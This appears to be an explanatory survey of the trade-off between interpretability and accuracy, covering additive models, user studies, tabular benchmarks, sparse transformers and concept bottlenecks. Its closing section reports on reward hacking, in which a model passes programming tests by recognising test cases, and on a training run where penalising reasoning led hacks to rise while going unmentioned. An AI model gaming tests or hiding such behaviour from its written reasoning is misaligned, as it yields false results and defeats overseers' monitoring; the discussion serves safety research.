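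*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) shows how quickly pair terms make an additive model hard to read. In a model of bicycle rentals, the effect of the hour of day was spread over one curve and seven heat maps. The paper instead draws separate curves for stated conditions, such as one for working days, with peaks when people commute, and one for days off, with a broad peak around midday. In a test, 25 people answered questions more accurately from these plots than from heat maps.

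### What people do with a clear linear model

Even a correct reading may not help someone use a model well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw the same model as a black box. The model used either eight features or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the researchers chose nearly all of them so that both versions of the model gave the same rounded predictions.

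In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the apartment's price themselves. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing its predictions, while those who saw all eight weights of the eight-feature model did worse than those who saw no weights. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its weights, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

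The researchers also included apartments that the model overpriced. It valued each bathroom at $350,000 however many bedrooms there were, so it went badly wrong on a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the weights were often worse at correcting this mistake:

| Experiment | Participants | Estimates for the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|
| Original prices | 1,250 | Closer to the model's mistake with visible weights |
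| Prices divided by ten | 750 | Closer to the model's mistake with visible weights |
| Own estimate before seeing the model | 1,000 | No difference |
| Warning about unusual apartments for half the participants | 800 | Closer to the mistake with visible weights, but no difference after a warning |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout, which would explain why a warning removed the difference. The participants were laypeople working with one model, so engineers or doctors might do better. The researchers found the model's weak point by reading its weights and noticing the large weight on bathrooms. Reading a model may therefore be more useful for finding its failures than for making decisions with it.

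The eight-feature model also had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, because that number overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers say participants may have taken the negative weight for an error.

### Different ways of grasping a model

Räz gives the best defence of the classical models. He accepts that weights depend heavily on which features a model includes, but he considers this a problem for people who use the model to learn about the world. A person who sees the weights (3, −2) knows exactly which function the model computes.

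Räz argues that people understand linear models, decision trees and additive models in different ways. They understand a linear model through its formula, and if they change one input in one case, the effect they see holds for every case. They can't infer a tree's behaviour in one region from its behaviour in another, so they have to start at the top and see how it divides up the cases. With an additive model, they first see from the formula that they can consider the features separately, and then study each feature's plot.

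Räz names four things that make a model harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves and more interaction between features. These do not combine into one scale. A small tree can be readable despite its interactions because it is a short series of yes-or-no questions, while an additive model with no interactions can be hard to read if its curves are very irregular. Lipton took this kind of variety as a sign that interpretability is ill-defined. Räz compares it to the variety in mathematics, where different theorems need different methods of proof, but people can still check whether a given proof works.

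This defence answers much of the criticism. As with unstable trees, each of the conflicting curves from Florida correctly describes its own model. That is enough for a defendant to check her score, but not for a researcher to draw conclusions about reoffending.

The defence also depends on people grasping the formula. Räz says that people must be able to teach and verify this grasp, which makes experiments relevant. In the apartment study, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output. Räz can reply that understanding comes in degrees and declines as inputs are added, but eight inputs is few compared with the 46 in the pneumonia dataset that Chang and colleagues used.

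## What an interpretable model costs in accuracy on tabular data

Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns, as in a lender's records, where each row is a borrower and each column a feature. Linear models, additive models and decision trees mostly work on such data, so this is where they have the best chance of matching a black box. The common view in 2013 was that readable models are usually less accurate. In theory, a readable model can be much less accurate than a black box, equally accurate or even more accurate, depending on the data.

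### Why a constraint can raise or lower the error

Requiring a readable model restricts the training algorithm to a smaller class of functions, which cannot improve the best possible fit to the training cases. For example, an additive model is equivalent to one with pair terms that all equal zero, so the best model with pair terms fits the training cases at least as well as the best model without them.

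For new cases, statisticians divide the expected error into three parts:

test error = irreducible error + approximation error + estimation error

Irreducible error remains even with the best possible function of the features, because two borrowers with identical records may behave differently. Approximation error is the additional error of the best model in the class. Estimation error arises because the algorithm learns from a limited sample, so it usually picks a model somewhat worse than the best in its class. A smaller class may have a higher approximation error, but it usually has a lower estimation error because fewer of its models can fit coincidences in the sample.

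Suppose a simple class and a flexible class have these errors, in percentage points above the irreducible error:

| | Approximation | Estimation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple class | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Flexible class | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Simple class, ten times the data | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Flexible class, ten times the data | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

On the original data, the simple class is better by one point. If estimation error is inversely proportional to the amount of data, the two classes would tie with only a third more data, each with a total error of 5.5 points. With ten times as much data, the simple class would be worse by 2.6 points. A tie on a thousand records is therefore weak evidence of how the two classes would compare on a hundred thousand.

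This arithmetic assumes that training finds the best-fitting model in the class. The standard algorithm for trees is greedy and often fails to find it, so a poor result for trees may be partly due to the algorithm.

Approximation error depends on whether the real pattern has a shape that the class allows. If every feature affects the outcome independently of the others, an additive model has no approximation error at all. But take a lender who approves applicants who meet exactly one of two conditions. Let s(1,0) be an additive model's score for someone who meets only the first condition, and so on. Since the score is a sum with one term per condition,

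s(1,0) + s(0,1) = s(0,0) + s(1,1)

To classify everyone correctly, both scores on the left would have to be above the approval threshold and both on the right below it, which is impossible. An additive model can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75% of applicants if the combinations are equally common. With one pair term added, the model can classify all four correctly.

This repair is harder for patterns that involve many features at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* therefore predicts that additive models will perform worse on datasets dominated by such patterns, but will remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when datasets are small.

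A developer who has already trained a black box can roughly estimate how much an additive model would miss. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use partial dependence curves, each of which plots the model's average prediction as one feature varies and the others keep their values from the data. If the features are independent, the sum of these curves is the best additive approximation to the black box, and whatever it fails to reproduce must come from interactions. This is not guaranteed when features are correlated. On 13 real datasets, additive summaries built by other methods approximated the black box better than the summed curves in 48% of the comparisons, so a large gap between the sum and the black box does not prove that an additive model would do badly.

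### When many models are almost equally good

The case for expecting a small price rests on the size of the Rashomon set, the models in a class that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

R(ε) = {f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε}

where F is the class, f* is its best model and ε is the margin that counts as "nearly". Leo Breiman named the phenomenon after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The lender's income tree and savings tree, with error rates of 17.9% and 18.1%, both belong to the set for a margin of one percentage point.

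Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) argue in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* that a large Rashomon set, the set of models in a class that are accurate enough, probably contains a simple model. Suppose 1,000 simple models were scattered at random through a much larger class. If 1% of the class is accurate enough, the chance that none of the 1,000 is accurate enough is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. That chance rises to 99% if only one model in 100,000 is accurate enough. Simple models are not actually scattered at random, so the argument needs an assumption about how well they cover the larger class. The result is attractive because a developer could learn that a simple, accurate model probably exists before spending months looking for it.

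In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Rudin and two other colleagues ask why Rashomon sets should be large in fields such as lending and criminal justice. Their answer is that outcomes there are noisy. Part of the effect follows from simple arithmetic. If a random share p of the yes-or-no outcomes gets reversed, a model with error e on the original outcomes has an expected error of

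p + (1 − 2p)e

on the noisy ones. With p = 0.3, two models with errors of 5% and 10% end up with 32% and 34%. The gap has shrunk from five points to two, so more models fall within any fixed margin.

The paper also describes how noise affects the developer's choice of model. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complicated models do worse on held-out cases than in training. A developer who chooses by held-out error then moves to a simpler class, where a larger share of the models perform nearly as well as the best one.

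This is a good explanation of why simple models so often do well on data about people, but it does not prove that they always will. A large Rashomon set may still contain no simple model, because the simple models may all be among the less accurate ones in the class. A model can also be mathematically simple but unreadable, like a short tree that tests obscure features. The amount of noise also depends partly on what the developer has measured. If a lender adds bank transactions to its records, outcomes that looked random may become predictable, though perhaps only with a complicated model.

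The source of the noise also matters. If borrowers' fortunes really are that unpredictable, the better model in the example above gains only two percentage points. If clerks instead entered 30% of the outcomes wrongly, the model is still five points more accurate about what actually happened, but its measured gain is only two points because it is scored against the faulty records.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

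In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She criticises a chart that DARPA, the American defence research agency, printed in a call for proposals on explainable AI. The chart shows performance falling smoothly from one method to the next as explainability rises. Rudin objects that it is not based on data and that its axes have no units. She also doubts that a fair experiment could produce it, since comparing a decision tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would hardly be fair.

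Her main example is again COMPAS, the proprietary score for defendants. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of rules, produced her alternative from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
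3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On those records the list and COMPAS had similar rates of both correct and false alarms. This is a strong reason for a court not to pay for COMPAS, but weaker evidence that black boxes have no advantage. Rudin herself points out that experts designed COMPAS by hand from surveys, without using a standard machine learning algorithm. Matching it does not show that a rule list can match the best black box someone could train. For that broader claim she relies on other studies of reoffending, which found interpretable and standard machine learning methods about equally accurate under several definitions of the outcome.

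The credit example is a more direct test. In 2018 FICO released data on loan applicants for a public competition that asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a two-layer additive model. The first layer groups related features and gives each group a risk score, and the second combines the scores. The team reported that the model was as accurate as the neural networks they compared it with. Because the team built both sides of the comparison and used only one dataset, the result shows that a readable model can match a black box on credit data, but not how often one will.

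More fundamentally, Rudin objects to comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset. In her work on New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1%, while interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. The most accurate models were sparse, using a few features that the team had constructed over several such rounds. A sceptic could reply that one can also train a black box on the cleaned data. Rudin partly accepts this, suggesting black boxes as a baseline to show what accuracy is possible. So readable models may help improve the data without the final model having to be readable.

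Her claim is also narrower than the word "myth" suggests, covering only structured data with meaningful features. She allows that some high-stakes applications may need a black box, though she had not come across such a case. Three years later, in a survey of open problems titled *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and five colleagues repeated that most algorithms tend to reach similar accuracy on tabular data.

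### Comparisons across many datasets

A few favourable cases cannot establish how much accuracy interpretable models usually lose. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand had shown more than 15 years earlier that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. That supports trying simple models first, though whether the lost predictive power matters depends on the application.

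INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) summarises a test of many models on nearly 100 datasets. A more explainable model lost no accuracy in 70% of cases and lost some in the other 30%. A developer has to train both kinds of model to find out which group her own data belong to.

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on twenty datasets. They searched extensively for good settings for each model, using 68,500 runs in total, or about 245 for each pairing of model and dataset. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

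A strict trade-off would mean that nobody could ever gain readability without losing accuracy, and a few good counterexamples refute that. Black boxes could still outperform interpretable models in most cases, or outperform them by larger margins than the reverse.

Twenty datasets are also few for ranking models. *OmniTabBench* (2026) drew random subsets from a large collection of datasets and ranked the same models on each subset. When the subsets had fewer than 50 datasets, the ranking changed drastically from one to the next, and boosted trees or neural networks sometimes came first even though another model was best on average. The small sample could therefore have helped or hurt the additive models in the study by Kruschel and colleagues. The study's age is a more serious limitation, because its results were first released in September 2024, before the strongest of today's black boxes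 existed.

Billa and colleagues used far more data, with 137 datasets for predicting a number (regression) and 79 for predicting a yes-or-no outcome (classification). But all sixteen methods they tested count as interpretable, so without black boxes for comparison, their results measure only how much accuracy depends on the choice of interpretable model.

For regression, accuracy depends a great deal on which interpretable model is used. The Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model built from small trees, came first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data, was close behind, and the difference was not statistically significant. Single trees and ordinary linear models were in the bottom group. A developer who tries only a linear model and finds it inaccurate may therefore blame interpretability for errors that come from assuming a linear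 relationship. However, all the methods did about equally well where one feature was strongly correlated with the outcome.

In classification the ranking was much less clear. The Explainable Boosting Machine performed slightly better than the others, and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, performed poorly. The rest overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues could not predict from a dataset's characteristics which would perform best.

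Billa and colleagues found that symbolic regression did exceptionally well on small datasets but did worse relative to other methods as the number of cases grew. Its formulas stayed very short even when there was enough data to support longer ones. They ruled out a lack of training time and suspect that the rule for choosing among formulas penalised complexity too heavily. The results fit the division of error, since a preference for short formulas keeps estimation error low when data are scarce but leaves mainly approximation error when data are plentiful.

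GOSDT, the algorithm that searches for the best tree as a whole, produced trees with markedly fewer nodes than the standard algorithm's, and they predicted only slightly worse. Its main drawback was computing time, because it took about a hundred times as long to train. Methods that fit curves also took ten to a hundred times as long as the simplest methods.

Billa and colleagues repeated the comparison under distribution shift. For regression, they removed a quarter of the range of outcomes from the training data and tested on it, as if a model trained without the most expensive houses had to price them. The Explainable Boosting Machine and symbolic regression stayed near the top, while single trees fell in the ranking. Each leaf of a tree predicts an average of training outcomes, so a tree can never predict a price above the highest in its training data. For classification, they changed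 the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two, and the rankings again overlapped too much to separate most methods. The rankings compare readable models only with each other, so they don't show whether readable models handle shift better than black boxes.

### What tabular foundation models have changed

For years the strongest black boxes for tables were boosted trees, and the evidence above mostly compares readable models with them and similar models. In 2025 and 2026, tabular foundation models overtook them. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that developers train once, usually on millions of artificial tables. The user then gives it a whole table of past cases with their outcomes, together with the new cases, and it returns predictions in one pass without further training. TabPFN, from Prior Labs, is the best-known series.

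The best evidence comes from a public leaderboard that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up because they distrusted existing benchmarks. They examined 1,053 datasets that earlier studies had used and kept only 51, discarding duplicates, artificial tasks and data with quality problems, among others. Most models get 200 random combinations of settings on each dataset in addition to their defaults. The leaderboard then ranks them by Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, with a random forest on default settings fixed at 1,000. If one model is d points above another, the chance that it does better on a given dataset is estimated as

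1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 400 points means winning on about 91% of datasets.

When the leaderboard opened in June 2025, boosted trees were still strong, but the best neural networks had caught up with them. Foundation models dominated only on small datasets, and TabPFN was then limited to 10,000 training cases. By November, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reported the best results of any model on default settings for tables of up to 100,000 cases. The September 2026 version accepts up to a million cases.

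In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduce the October 2026 leaderboard, which had 99 entries. Their own model came eleventh, so they had little reason to favor the models at the top. The last column below shows the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than the model's, averaged across datasets.

| Model | Type | Elo | Best method's error is lower by |
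|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost, tuned | boosted trees | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine, tuned | additive | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost, default | boosted trees | 1,209 | 20.8% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine, default | additive | 1,192 | 22.2% |
| Linear model, tuned | linear | 988 | 33.8% |

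With default settings, the additive model is almost level with boosted trees. After tuning, XGBoost leads by 105 points, so the additive model should win on about 35 datasets in 100. The averages in the last column, taken at face value, put its error only 3% or 4% higher. Researchers who said before 2025 that the trade-off was small were roughly right about the black-box models available to them.

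The gap between the additive model and the foundation models is much wider. TabPFN-3.5 is 605 points above the tuned additive model, which corresponds to winning on 97% of datasets, and the additive model's error is roughly 16% higher. XGBoost's boosted trees are also a black box, and they trail TabPFN-3.5 by nearly as much, so most of the gap is not due to the additive model's readability.

The division of error suggests why this happened. Simple models did well on small datasets because their estimation error was low. A foundation model has already learned from a vast number of other tables which kinds of pattern are plausible, so it needs less data to find a good one, much as a constrained model does, but it can still represent complicated patterns. That would explain why foundation models first took the lead on small tables, where readable models had seemed safest.

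These models are also opaque in an unusual way. After training an additive model, the lender can throw away its old records and keep a set of curves. A foundation model produces no separate formula for the lender's data, so working through any prediction by hand would require both the network's weights (220 million in TabPFN-3.5) and the entire table of past cases.

The figures for tuned models come from weighted combinations of many trained models. Averaging the scores of several additive models gives another additive model, with averaged curves, but averaging their probabilities generally gives a model that is not exactly additive. Someone who insists on an exactly additive model might therefore have to accept slightly lower accuracy than the table shows. The leaderboard also includes no single small decision tree, so it gives no estimate of how much accuracy the most easily simulated models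 would lose.

TabArena covers only datasets for which a random split into training and test cases is appropriate. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) acknowledges that foundation models have been weaker on harder kinds of data. A second benchmark, BeyondArena, includes tests on groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital, and on cases from a later period. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first on it overall, but tuned conventional neural networks still did better on grouped, temporal and large datasets. When Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, its model matched them on the grouped and temporal datasets.

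The BeyondArena results that Cheng and colleagues report include linear models but no additive models. On the 98 classification datasets, the tuned linear model scored 160 points below tuned XGBoost, which corresponds to beating it on about 28% of datasets. Even a linear model is therefore sometimes the better choice, although this should not be assumed without a test.

Readable models might recover some of their lost accuracy with help from foundation models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses foundation models to choose which interactions to include in an additive model. This could reduce approximation error without adding dozens of heat maps, but each added interaction still makes the model harder to read.

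### How much a small gap matters

Studies often report gaps as differences in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a black box has an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model has an AUC of 0.900. Given 1,000 pairs, each with one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the black box would put about 83 in the wrong order and the additive model about 100. A study could correctly report this gap as a loss of 1.7 percentage points or as about 20% more misordered pairs.

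The lender can't tell from either description how much money is at stake, because AUC covers every cut-off and a lender uses only one. The two models might rank applicants near that cut-off the same way and differ only on applicants whom both would reject, in which case the gap in AUC costs the lender nothing. Or they might differ near the cut-off, where the ranking affects who gets a loan. To find out, the lender has to compare the approvals and refusals that each model would produce and attach a cost to each kind of mistake.

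A small gap may also be due to chance. With 100 defaulters and 100 repayers in the test set, an AUC of 0.900 has a standard error of about 0.02, which is larger than the gap in the example. A small hospital may therefore be unable to tell which of two models is better for its own patients. A bank with a million loans can measure the gap precisely and has more to gain from closing it.

### Labour, computing time and the people who use the model

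Readable models also differ from black boxes in ways besides accuracy that affect how well they serve their purpose. A good readable model can take more skilled work to build, as constructing the features for New York's power grid did. Rudin complains that researchers now learn deep learning but not interpretable methods, and that software toolkits offer little help with them.

Foundation models have made the alternative less work, because the leading ones run on default settings without tuning. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 beat AutoGluon, a system that automatically tunes and combines many models, by 130 Elo points in a fifth of the time. An organisation with no data scientist may value this convenience more than the extra accuracy, but it would also skip the inspection that exposed false assumptions in the New York records.

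Models differ in when they need the most computing. Billa and colleagues capped the final training of every model at five minutes, so even with GOSDT's hundredfold increase in training time, a lender that retrains once a month would spend a negligible amount on computing compared with an analyst's salary. Once trained, an additive model needs only a few look-ups and a sum for each prediction, which any computer can do. Prior Labs measured the speed of TabPFN-3.5 on a graphics processor with 96 gigabytes of memory. The model can process the past cases once, store the result, and then score a new case in well under a second. Above about 128,000 past cases, doubling their number roughly quadruples the time needed to process them.

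When a person makes the final decision, the combined accuracy of the person and the model matters most. A less accurate model could still lead to better decisions if people understood it well enough to correct its mistakes. This defence of readable models assumes that users understand them better than other models.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *It's Just Not That Simple*, a study of models for two areas of public policy. They measured how well people understood each model instead of classing models as explainable by type. They checked whether participants could anticipate a model's output and correct it when it was wrong, and asked how well participants thought they understood the model and how much they trusted it. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also that the supposedly interpretable models were no more explainable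 to people than the black boxes.

Bell and colleagues suggest two reasons. Interpretable models may be harder to understand than their reputation implies, and extra information about a model may confuse people. This is consistent with the apartment-price experiment, in which seeing all eight weights made people worse at predicting the model's output.

If the same holds for a lender's staff, giving up accuracy for a readable model would not help them make better decisions. Readability could still help the developers, who have the training and time to study the model, as it helped the researchers in the apartment study find their model's weak point.

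## What interpretability costs in neural networks and language models

On tabular data, a developer can train a readable model and a black box and compare their accuracy. For images and text, no small readable model is competitive, because a single pixel or word often means little out of context. A handwritten 7 moved slightly to the right is still a 7, even though the brightness of many pixels changes. The meaning of "bank" depends on whether the text is about rivers or savings. Handling such data requires a model in which many features interact, which in practice means a neural network.

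A developer can constrain a network during training so that people can read parts of it, but this lowers its capability or takes more computing. Alternatively, she can train it freely and study it afterwards. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the field that attempts this by analysing a network's internal mechanisms. Studying a finished network leaves its capability intact, but it takes labour and can produce false explanations. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many standard methods can give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

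### Forcing most weights to zero

One suspected reason neural networks are hard to interpret is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to discourage superposition in small transformers by leaving each neuron only a few connections. Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Their attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and their other layers process each position separately.

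Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

loss = average of −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 86% would have a loss of about 0.15.

After each training step, the method keeps the largest weights in every layer and sets the rest to zero. It starts by keeping every weight and gradually keeps fewer, until only about one in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models.

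To measure whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code. In one of them, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the network that can do the task without the rest:

1. Give every node a switch. The nodes are the neurons and the points where layers read or write information.
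2. When a switch is off, hold that node at its average value over the training data, so that it carries no information about the current case.
3. Train the switches to keep both the loss on the task and the number of active nodes low.
4. Take the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15 on the task, and count the nonzero weights that connect its nodes.

They also did this for an ordinary, dense model with about the same loss on Python code in general. The comparison is fairer with matched losses, since a weaker model might have smaller circuits merely because it does less. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average, and the ratio was similar when the researchers set a higher or lower target loss for the tasks.

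The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to where the closing mark belongs. The model could still do the tasks when the researchers switched off everything outside the circuits, but it did much worse when they switched off only the circuits.

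A person can follow this circuit about as easily as a small decision tree, but it covers only one of the many things the model does. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They also needed to know the task to find each circuit. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that someone might trace the circuit without knowing its task. A circuit that counts nested brackets has 283, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task.

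### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues plot each model's loss on Python code against the size of its circuits. The models that no other model beats on both measures form the capability-interpretability frontier. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero shrinks the circuits but raises the loss, which trades capability for interpretability.

A larger network can be both more interpretable and more effective. Suppose a layer connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons and keeps 10,000 nonzero weights, or ten per neuron. If the developer doubles the inputs and the neurons but keeps the same number of nonzero weights, each neuron has only five connections to read. The layer can also represent more functions, because those weights can occupy four million possible positions instead of one million.

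Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Better methods could remove some of the waste, such as neurons that never become active, but Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while many language models have billions.

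They therefore suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its internal activity and that of a dense model. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. A developer might use this method only for worrying behaviour, such as deception, without having to make the whole model readable.

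### Explaining single weights

A small circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether one short rule could describe when a weight matters in general. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had another language model propose 100 rules from those passages. A rule might be that the weight matters after a quotation mark.

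Removing a useful weight raises the loss. To pass, a rule has to meet two conditions:

- restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the rise;
- restoring it only where the rule does not apply undoes at most 25%.

For example, suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.0002, it undoes 80% of the increase and meets the first condition. A rule must also cover at most half of the text, because otherwise a rule that always applies would pass.

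| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled. The two story models have the same architecture, so the difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is the best evidence that sparsity helps. The last row shows the danger of false explanations, because 12% of the weights in that model seemed to have an explanation and almost all of those explanations turned out to be false.

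Even in the best sparse model, only 15% of the nonzero weights had a reliable rule, rising to about a quarter among weights with large effects. Some of the weights without one may have a simple role that the language model failed to describe. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Building named concepts into a network

Another approach is to choose in advance what some parts of the network should represent. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a list of concepts and then makes its prediction from those estimates:

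input → concepts → prediction

A model that identifies birds might estimate the wing colour and beak shape, then use a linear model to choose the species from these. If the model gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct it and see how the prediction changes. The developer has to pay for training data labelled with wing colour and beak shape as well as species.

A model can lose accuracy because its list of concepts is incomplete. If two species differ only in leg colour and the list omits it, the model cannot tell them apart even if it estimates every listed concept perfectly. Hybrid models, described in the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), add a side channel with no named concepts. This recovers some of the lost accuracy, but a reader can no longer explain the whole prediction from the concepts.

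Only the second step of a concept bottleneck is readable. The network that estimates the concepts remains a black box, as in the tree whose single question was about a neural network's risk score. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add that the estimates can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Suppose the network scores red wings as 0.9 for one species and 0.8 for another. A reader sees "red wings" both times, but the linear model can use the difference to tell the species apart. Almudévar and colleagues propose a training penalty that discourages each estimate from carrying information about anything except its own concept.

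The largest recent attempt to use this idea for language is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a library of over 33,000 concepts and a program that labelled more than a trillion tokens with them. They placed a concept module just before the model's output layer, so the score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from known concepts and an unnamed remainder, much as an additive model's score is a sum of curves. A user can strengthen or suppress a concept to change the output.

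Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. The difference in training could explain some or all of the gap, so this comparison doesn't show how much interpretability itself reduces performance. In a better test, Madsen and colleagues trained a series of smaller models with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of computing. They report that the module reduced performance by a small amount that stayed fixed as scale increased, while their measures of interpretability improved.

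They used these smaller models to forecast the loss of Steerling-8B and were off by at most 0.11. An error of 0.11 corresponds to a difference of about 12% in the probability a model typically gives the right token, so the forecast is too rough to rule out a performance penalty that grows slowly with model size. The result still contradicts the idea that language models must give up ever more performance to stay readable as they grow.

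Steerling sacrifices much less than a sparse transformer, partly because it makes less of the network readable. Its concept module has only 4% of the parameters. A reader can see that a concept raised the probability of a word, but the layers that activated the concept are as hard to follow as in other transformers. Gao and colleagues tried to make those inner layers readable as well. Neither project shows how to make a language model fully readable without sacrificing too much.

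### Keeping written reasoning informative

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls this chain of thought a boon for safety researchers, who can read it to check a model's behaviour. Reading it requires neither special tools nor a constrained network. But the text may leave out what led to the answer, as the paper's title indicates.

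A different drawback is that keeping the reasoning informative limits how developers can train the model. Suppose a developer reads that a model plans to pass a programming test by recognising the test cases instead of solving the problem. This is reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The developer could penalise such reasoning, but the model may then learn to hack without writing about it. Developers who want to keep reading honest plans therefore have to give up this training signal. Olah had a similar worry about rewarding models for showing their work.

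Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has figures from a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | up 26% |
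| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning might have thought the problem was shrinking. If the signs in the solutions fairly measure the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model wrote about hacking roughly as often at the end as at the beginning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

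The figures show the damage from using the signal but don't directly measure the benefit developers lose by not using it. In this run the benefit was probably small, since hacking increased anyway, though it might have increased more without the penalty. Reasoning may also be incomplete even when developers don't penalise it. Cheng notes that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not exist yet.

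### Reading the neurons of ordinary networks

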